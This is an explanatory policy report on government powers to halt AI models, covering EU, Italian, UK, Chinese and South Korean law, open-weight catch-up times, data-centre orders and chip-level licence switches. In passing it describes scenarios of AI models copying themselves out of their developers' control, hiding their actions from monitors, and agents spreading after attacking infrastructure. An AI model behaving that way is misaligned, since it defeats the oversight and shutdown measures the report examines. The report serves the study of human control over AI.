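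The most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider to build in a stop button that brings the system to a safe halt. The organisation using the system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. Even without an order, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and the organisation using it must suspend use if it sees a serious danger.

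None of this is binding yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. From those dates, authorities will also be able to demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous.

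### What the code of practice requires

In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed, although Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

That chapter goes further than the Seoul commitments. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. The code therefore clearly covers models already on the market, whereas the Seoul text left doubt about whether it did.

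Each company still defines acceptable risk for itself, as it does in its own safety framework. The code asks for measurable risk levels and a safety margin, and the AI Office can examine both. If Marlow set a limit, exceeded it and left the model running, the Commission could use this as evidence that Marlow had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risks. The code is not law, so the Commission could not fine Marlow for breaking the code alone, but it takes commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

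The code also sets deadlines for reporting emergencies to officials. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control, within five days. Both deadlines are shorter than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act, but a copied model could still run for days before officials are told.

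### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national privacy authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot processes personal data whenever someone logs in and types a question, so an order to stop processing can take it offline.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people and did not check users' ages. It gave OpenAI 20 days to respond.

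OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy by 1 April. On 11 April, the Garante listed the changes it required before it would lift the order, and the service returned on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, offered to delete false information about them and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The order gave OpenAI a strong reason to make these changes quickly, and the Garante could issue it without first proving its whole case.

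The investigation continued long after the block ended. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The ruling came too late to affect the 2023 block, which had kept ChatGPT offline for four weeks.

The block stopped ordinary users in Italy from opening ChatGPT. OpenAI could limit it to Italy because it could tell roughly where a connection came from, whereas Anthropic in June 2026 would have needed to know each user's nationality. People in Italy could still get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the coding output of Italian developers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered,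 while use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy throughout.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, would now find it harder to repeat its order against OpenAI. In 2023 the company had no establishment in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act against it. It has since opened one in Ireland, so the Irish authority now leads on its cases. The Garante could still act alone in an urgent case, but its measures could last no more than three months.

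### Italy and DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante disagreed, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately and opened an investigation.

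The chatbot's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order. People could often still use the chatbot through the website or an app they had already installed. OpenAI had carried out the 2023 order itself, but DeepSeek denied being subject to Italian law and so had much less reason to comply. The Garante has not announced a final decision, and there is no known court ruling on the order. DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate consumer-protection case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers.

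In June 2025, after DeepSeek had ignored a request to withdraw its app from Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it. This approach does not require the developer's cooperation, but it affects only downloads from those stores.

DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so an Italian company could download the model and run it on its own servers without sending any data to China. The Garante's order concerned what DeepSeek did with people's data and did not address those copies. A company running its own copy was responsible for its own data processing.

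## What powers do the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have?

British ministers could probably order a dangerous AI model off servers in the United Kingdom under a general emergency law, but they have no power designed for this. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service and can have foreign services blocked. South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop violating the country's AI law, though the fine for refusing is small.

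### Emergency regulations in the United Kingdom

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the UK government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without Parliament's prior approval. The King makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if this procedure would cause serious delay.

The Act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. The Act does not mention AI, but its definition is broad enough to cover emergencies caused by AI. For example, if Marlow's model, running on rented servers near London, broke into the control systems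 of several water companies, the break-in would qualify as an emergency provided it threatened serious disruption to the water supply.

The emergency must also have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be urgently needed to prevent or limit it, and existing laws must be too weak, too slow or too uncertain to rely on. If tests showed that a model could attack water companies but it had not done so, the first of these conditions would not be met unless ministers had evidence that an attack was coming.

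Once ministers meet the conditions, they can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including banning an activity or requisitioning property. They could order the data centre to turn off Marlow's machines, or send officials to do it. The regulations must be proportionate, and cannot amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. They lapse seven days after a minister lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones. A court can also strike them down.

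No government is known to have used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and new legislation instead. The bigger problem for an AI emergency is that the Civil Contingencies Act does not require anyone to prepare for a shutdown. A minister might have the necessary legal power but not know which building the model was in, whom to call, or whether the operator could turn off Marlow's machines without also turning off a bank's.

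A narrower power in the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend a company's right to provide a network or communications service, on grounds of public safety or national security. A suspension might cut a data centre's external connections, but Parliament wrote the power for telecoms companies, and Marlow could dispute whether it covers an AI service.

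### The kill switch amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services and extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT. The bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in April 2026, so the government carried it over into the next session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

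Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to the bill in amendment NC12. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked on it with him. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would have allowed ministers to create the power later by regulations, rather than creating it directly.

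Under those regulations, the Secretary of State could have ordered a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe that

- something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network,
- the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

A risk counted as catastrophic if it was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Ministers could have acted before any of these harms occurred, but only after the network compromise. The definition covered AI acting "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so a criminal's use of Marlow's model would have counted too. The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress is less clear about whether such use counts.

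The minister could have shut down a whole data centre or an AI system within it, but only if the AI system that caused the problem was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Marlow's current model would meet this test, but its half-trained successor and any model that only Marlow's staff could use would not.

Some claims for NC12 therefore look too strong. It would not have helped until an AI was in wide or essential use and had contributed to a compromise, but in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, says it would also help if somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says NC12 could have become the first law to define superintelligence. The words it quotes come from a list of topics for a six-monthly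 report to Parliament and would not have triggered a shutdown.

NC12's main advantage over the Civil Contingencies Act was that it would have made data centre operators prepare for a shutdown. They would have had to install the equipment needed to carry one out, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this crime or might be about to, officials could have closed the building or turned off the systems themselves. The US government had no such arrangement in June 2026, when it depended on Anthropic's staff to take the company's models offline.

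The checks on ministers would have been weaker. The Secretary of State would have had to report an order to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Emergency regulations lapse without Parliament's approval, but an order would have stayed in force even if Parliament disapproved of it. NC12 also set no time limit on a shutdown.

Under NC12, an operator could have asked the High Court to cancel or change enforcement action that officials took because they suspected it of not complying, or to award compensation. This right did not cover the original order, so an operator that obeyed at once would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. Computer Weekly reports that operators would have received as much notice as possible, but NC12 required written notice only of action that officials had already taken.

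Closing a whole data centre could also do a lot of damage. In the Commons debate on 16 June, a Liberal Democrat MP said that about 55 percent of central government organisations kept over 60 percent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American providers, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The MP was arguing for less dependence on foreign technology, but the figures are a reason to be careful with NC12. If Marlow rented its servers from one of those providers, closing the building might take government services offline too. Stopping only Marlow's model would avoid this if the operator could identify the machines running it, which it could test in regular drills.

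### Why did the government refuse?

The Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords without NC12. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a version of NC12 there, and in early September peers called a kill switch a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected a call for a "kill switch", saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). This is a fair warning about models that run abroad. Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). If Marlow served its British customers from Virginia, closing every data centre in Britain would not stop the model.

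But the sponsors of NC12 had proposed a power over data centres in Britain, for cases where the dangerous system was running there. Being able to stop those systems is still useful, even if others are out of reach. The title of Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, describes this more accurately than the Cabinet Office did. On that view, the other half of the problem is British firms' reliance on foreign technology, which would take years to reduce.

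A week before the refusal, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Restricting access might work against a foreign model where a shutdown order would not, because the government could require British companies to stop using it or block connections to it.

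### What the government proposed instead

In February 2026 the government opposed adding special rules for AI to the bill. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a minister resisted AI-specific incident reporting because the bill was "technology-agnostic". By the autumn, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, the government had become more willing to single out AI.

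On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also said the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control. His examples, none of which involved stopping a model, were reporting near misses, reducing AI risk across organisations and learning from incidents.

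Much of the statement concerned defence. Government experts had used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan announced an extension of this work. Unlike a shutdown power, repairing software protects the target wherever the attacking model is running, but it does not help if the attacker finds a flaw first.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and set the details later through secondary legislation, which they write under powers Parliament has given them.

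Smith, a critic of the amendment, thinks it would do much more, giving officials wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The amendment could also apply to foreign developers. If a British energy company used Marlow's model, Marlow might count as one of its critical suppliers and come under the bill, even if it had no office in Britain.

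Even Smith does not describe a power to switch off a model. Inspection and penalties could still pressure Marlow to withdraw its model, and Smith worries that they will keep useful models out of Britain. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. A company that stays out of Britain to avoid inspection does not become safer, and it may keep running the same model elsewhere while British security staff lose a tool for finding flaws.

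### Could a national-security direction compel a halt?

Clause 43 of the bill would also give the Secretary of State a more general power to direct a regulated organisation to act when an actual or threatened compromise of its computer systems endangers national security. The direction must be necessary and proportionate.

It could include "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). Narayan told the committee that this list was deliberately incomplete, so that ministers could respond to new threats. The wording seems broad enough to cover turning off servers.

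It is harder to say who would receive the direction. Suppose Marlow's model is running in a British data centre and attacks a hospital's network. The hospital's systems are under threat, so if the hospital is a regulated organisation, the minister could direct it to disconnect them. But the data centre's own systems are working normally and have not been compromised, so the minister may not be able to direct the data centre to shut the model down. The government might argue that the model threatens the data centre as well. That argument would be easier to make if the model had escaped its owner's control and was spreading between machines, but weak if Marlow was knowingly running it for a paying customer.

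Marlow itself may not be a regulated organisation. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a Lords amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers. They proposed it to find out whether the bill already covers generative AI models. If it does not, a minister could reach Marlow only by treating it as a supplier to a regulated organisation or by giving the order to the data centre.

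In August the government proposed another kind of direction. Ministers could order providers of essential services to stop using technology from suppliers that ministers considered a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). A water company might have to stop using a particular Chinese model, for example. The order would work wherever the model ran, because it would bind the customer, but everyone else could keep using the model.

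Ministers could keep some of these orders secret. The Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer objected that ministers could withhold a clause 43 direction from Parliament on security grounds, and asked for reports to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material. Narayan replied that ministers would lay directions before Parliament unless that would harm national security. This does not really answer Spencer's objection, since a direction that disabled a widely used AI system might be one that ministers wanted to keep secret. A related clause could also bar a company from reporting a security risk to its usual regulator while the company fixed the problem.

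None of these powers was law by the end of November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, the government said it "will pass" the bill and promised a further amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs that day that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants other countries to agree to four principles, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". For now, British ministers who wanted to shut down a model would have to use the Civil Contingencies Act or ask the company to stop.

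### What Chinese regulators can order

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures are binding, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

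A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report the problem. If a user uses the service to break the law, the company must act against that user, for instance by suspending the account. Regulators may inspect the service and ask about its training data and algorithms.

If a company violates the measures, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. In serious cases, these laws allow them to close a website or app or revoke a business licence. Where no other law sets a penalty, they may issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they may order it to suspend the service. These penalties require a violation, not just a danger, but Chinese law forbids so much content, including anything that incites people to undermine state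 power, that regulators would seldom have trouble finding one.

An earlier set of rules, in force since January 2023, comes closer to an emergency power. These rules cover "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, which includes chatbots. When regulators find that such a service poses a fairly large information-security risk, they may require the provider, or the company supplying its technology, to suspend new registrations, updates or other services. They do not have to find a violation first. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon may not count as an information-security risk, however, because the rules are mostly about content and data.

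Chinese regulators can also stop a service before it launches. A generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. In practice, a chatbot for the general public needs official acceptance before launch, so Chinese officials have less need than US officials to withdraw a model days after its release. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies block access to it from China, but this does not affect its servers abroad.

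The Cybersecurity Law contains a broader emergency power over networks. The State Council, China's cabinet, may approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area to protect national security and public order during a major incident. Even before the law existed, the government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009. If an AI model was attacking other systems from a data centre, officials could use the power to isolate the surrounding area. However, the model might keep running, and everyone else nearby would lose their connections too. An amendment to the law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, which supports research and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not create a separate power to shut down a model.

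China's official guidance goes further than its laws on the risk of losing control of AI. The national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework lists loss of control as a risk and calls for people to keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene when something goes badly wrong. But a company commits no offence by ignoring it. No binding national rule is known to require Chinese developers to build a shutdown switch into their frontier models, so regulators could order a company to suspend a chatbot without knowing how quickly the company could stop the underlying model.

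### What South Korea's minister can order

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Minister of Science and ICT enforces it. If the minister learns of a possible violation, officials may demand documents and inspect the company. If they confirm the violation, the minister may order the company to stop or correct it.

The order therefore depends on which duties the company has broken. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's SB 1047, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. If Marlow skipped this work for a model it offered in South Korea, the minister could order it to comply, and might argue that Marlow had to suspend the model until it did. If Marlow had met all the Act's requirements and the model still turned out to be dangerous,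 the minister would have no violation to stop.

The Act also covers "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care, energy supply or decisions about loans and jobs. Companies that provide these systems must manage their risks and make sure people oversee them. The minister may publish detailed measures for this, but can only recommend that companies follow them. An emergency stop button is therefore recommended rather than required, although a company without one might be unable to obey an order to end a violation.

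A company that ignores an order faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's turnover-based fines. The South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adjust. The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects people in South Korea, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative, to whom the minister could send an order.

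South Korea's privacy regulator got a chatbot partly withdrawn before the Act took effect. In February 2025 DeepSeek removed its app from South Korean app stores after the regulator recommended a suspension over how it handled personal data. New users could not download the app until late April, about ten weeks later. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open. DeepSeek followed the recommendation even though it had resisted a binding order from Italy's regulator a few weeks earlier.

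## How far does a shutdown order reach?

A shutdown order binds the company it names, and it stops a model only on the machines that company controls. It can work well against a model that runs only on servers the developer owns or rents. Once other people hold the weights, an order to the developer has almost no effect on their copies.

### Who has to obey?

Suppose Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Secretary of Homeland Security orders an AI company called Marlow to shut down its current model. Marlow earns enough to fall under the law, so it has to obey. If it doesn't, the secretary can fine it or ask the attorney general to take it to court. Anyone can check whether the website has stopped responding, but it is harder to tell whether Marlow's own staff are still running the model.

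*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates on-site inspections and cloud companies' billing records as usable today. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested this software against operators who are trying to hide their work. It also would not show which model the machines were working on, so inspectors would still have to look at Marlow's files and logs.

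The order does not bind the cloud company that rents servers to Marlow, because renting out machines probably does not count as operating the model. If the cloud company also sells access to the model, it may earn enough from those sales to be a covered company itself, and the secretary could then send it a separate order. A federal court injunction would reach further, because it also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant break it. A cloud company that knowingly kept Marlow's model running could be in contempt, and its records would be evidence of whether it had turned off the machines.

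Most of the two thousand firms that build on the model never hold the weights, so they lose access when Marlow stops it. Nobody has to enforce the order against them, although they may need to halt agents still carrying out earlier instructions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product for this, which can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials an agent needs.

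If the hospital chain has a licensed copy in its own data centre, Marlow could withdraw the licence, assuming the contract allows it, and sue if the hospitals kept using the model. The secretary could not order the hospitals to stop, because they do not offer the model to anyone else and so are not a covered company. Officials could still subpoena the hospitals' records under the AI Kill Switch Act to find out whether the copy was running.

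Marlow published the weights of an older model two years ago, and thousands of people may have downloaded them. An order to Marlow does not bind these people. Many open-weight licences are irrevocable, so Marlow may be unable to withdraw its permission. The bill also exempts anyone who uses a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. Congress could ban possession of the weights, but officials would have no practical way to check what is on private computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that releasing weights permanently removes a developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

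Officials could still target the most visible copies. A company that sells access to a published model has a website, customers and rented servers, so a law could make it stop. A law could also require platforms such as Hugging Face to remove the file. Removing it would make the model less convenient to get, which would probably deter casual users more than determined ones.

A thief who has copied Marlow's weights is already breaking the law, so a shutdown order adds little. Police could prosecute a thief they had identified, and a cloud company could turn off machines the thief had rented. Neither is likely if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Laws that require companies to protect their weights before a theft are more useful here.

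An American developer has to obey American law wherever its machines are, so an order to Marlow would in practice cover the servers it rents in Ireland. The June 2026 order ended access to Anthropic's two models worldwide. But if an independent company in Singapore runs a licensed copy, only Singapore's authorities can force it to stop. The bill lets the secretary investigate abroad where other laws allow it, but it doesn't let the secretary give orders to foreign companies that have no connection to the United States. An American ban on a Chinese developer's service would leave the model running for users outside the United States.

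### How much time does an order buy?

Stopping a model may remove a danger that comes from its own behaviour, such as a tendency to hide its actions from monitors. But if the danger is what the model can do for a criminal, stopping it helps only until an open-weight model can do the same. The time it takes the best open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long such an order would help.

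*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Fable 5, and its weights became public on 4 November, 145 days after the June order against Anthropic. From that date, anyone could have downloaded a model that was more capable by this measure, even if the Commerce Department had never lifted its controls.

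Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking, which was the government's concern in June. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. An order to the model's developer cannot remove that ability from people who already have the weights.

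Measuring the gap this way may overstate it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also measures how long an open model takes to reach a closed model's earlier score. It warns that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky on the test, which can favour closed models because testers usually run more closed models.

All these estimates count from the day the closed model came out, so a later order gains less time. Suppose Marlow releases a model on 1 January that makes it much easier to attack power grids, and open-weight models are six months behind. A shutdown order on 2 January would come almost six months before open-weight models caught up. If officials didn't discover the danger until 1 May, an order that day would come only about two months before.

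The estimates also cover only the past. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, holding back an unreleased model could gain more time than withdrawing a released one.

AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. An order that cuts everyone off wastes some of that time, so a better order would exempt security teams, as the Commerce Department eventually did for about 100 organisations using Mythos 5. Open weights can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. A defender with its own copy of a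 model can keep using it when someone else is ordered to shut theirs down.

A government could try to lengthen the gap by restricting the publication of weights. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban would not have stopped Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models.

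### Orders to the data centre

A government could send its order to the data centre instead of the developer. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules, and Ansari rates this kind of control as ready to use. Such an order does not require the developer's help, which matters if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of the model. It can also stop copies that the developer never controlled, such as a stolen copy running on rented machines.

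But the operator often doesn't know what its customers are running, so it may have to turn off everything Marlow rents, whereas Marlow's engineers can stop one model and leave the rest of the company's work alone. A large AI system also runs on many computers, perhaps in several companies' buildings, so Axios is right that there is no single plug to pull. Ordering both Marlow and the operators to act would often work better than ordering only one of them, because Marlow could identify the machines and each operator could confirm that they were off. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to be able to turn off the machines a customer was using for its models.

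Ansari considers jurisdiction the main limit on a shutdown order, because customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules. A cloud company also doesn't control machines that Marlow owns and keeps in its own building, so officials would have to know about those machines and order Marlow to turn them off.

A data-centre order also becomes less useful as capable models get smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A year after an order, someone with a good home computer might be able to run a model as capable as the one officials had stopped.

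### Chips that need a licence to run

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building an off switch into each AI chip, using thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or passing data along, and would allow it only while the chip had a valid licence.

The block would generate a random number and send it, probably through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer. The issuer would sign the number with a secret key and return it. The block would check the signature and, if it was genuine, add a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation would reduce the allowance by one. At zero, the block would stop working, and if enough blocks stopped, the chip would be useless.

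The chip would switch itself off unless someone kept renewing its licence. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place and not connected to the internet. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

The issuer would shut down a group of chips by not renewing their licences. Unlike an order to the developer, this could stop stolen or downloaded weights in any country, as long as they were running on such chips. But the licence applies to the chip, not the model, so refusing it would also stop everything else on that machine. The issuer would also have to know which chips were running the dangerous model.

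The design carries risks of its own:

- Someone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and the off switch would no longer work.
- If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently.
- If the connection to the issuer failed for long enough, chips would stop even though their owners had done nothing wrong.

Petrie suggests guarding against theft by requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys, and against loss by keeping backups in different places. Licences could last for days to protect users from network failures. That would also slow a shutdown, since a chip whose licence had three days left when the issuer refused to renew it could keep running for those three days.

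Ansari considers the political objection bigger than the technical ones. Whoever controls the licences could disable other countries' computers, and many governments would not accept that. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out the details, and reaching agreement might be slow in an emergency.

No working prototype of a chip with this kind of off switch is publicly known. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work had begun when Ansari's survey came out in April 2026, the switch would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would still work without a licence.

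American law is not moving towards requiring a kill switch in AI chips. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips. Nvidia says it wants no kill switches in its chips, but CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill's text rules out requiring them. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites a congressman who says Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips.

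Knowing where chips are would help officials direct a shutdown order, though the proposed Chip Security Act covers only chips outside the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman also objects that the inspections the bill allows are "periodic" rather than random, which would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, probably including this one, to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

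### When people depend on the model

Even an order that reaches every copy may be hard to use if people rely on the model. If Marlow's hospital customers use it to summarise patients' notes before surgery, a sudden shutdown could delay operations. A bank might lose its check for fraudulent payments, and a benefits office might stop processing claims. Kelly reports a survey by Proton in which 74 percent of respondents feared losing access to services. Proton has a commercial interest in that fear because it sells European alternatives to American online services, but the June order showed that the fear was reasonable.

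The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the problem mainly by requiring the secretary to consider milder steps, such as a return to an earlier version, when writing the rules for companies. The steps are meant to match the severity and urgency of the risk, so Marlow might first disable the model's ability to write code and shut it down only if that failed. The secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

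The secretary could consider all this and still leave it out of the rules. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat the instruction about infrastructure. It requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, which is different from weighing the incident against the harm of a shutdown. Marlow wouldn't have to notify users until it received the order, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown only when the software stopped responding.

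An earlier version would help only if Marlow had kept it ready, with enough servers to take over the work, and the hospitals had tested it on their own records. The earlier version might also have the same fault, especially if Marlow made the new model by training the old one further. Another company's model would be less likely to share the fault, but the hospitals would need a second contract and more testing. They could also go back to doing the work by hand if enough staff still knew how.

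If the law required a fallback to be in place before a hospital or bank started to depend on a model, a shutdown would do less harm. Officials would also be more willing to order one, because Marlow could no longer argue that stopping its model would close emergency rooms.

### How ready are governments?

Much of the evidence on readiness comes from tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts act out a crisis. The research institute RAND has run 52 of these on advanced AI, using nine scenarios, according to Girven.

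*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the participants did not at first know who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

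Participants in all four sessions wanted to shut down the affected systems but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They had no list of which systems to disconnect first, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the systems. They also wanted a detailed plan made in advance, backups for critical infrastructure, and a faster way to find out who had launched an attack. Until officials know who launched an attack, they might not know whom to order to do what, even with full power to order a shutdown.

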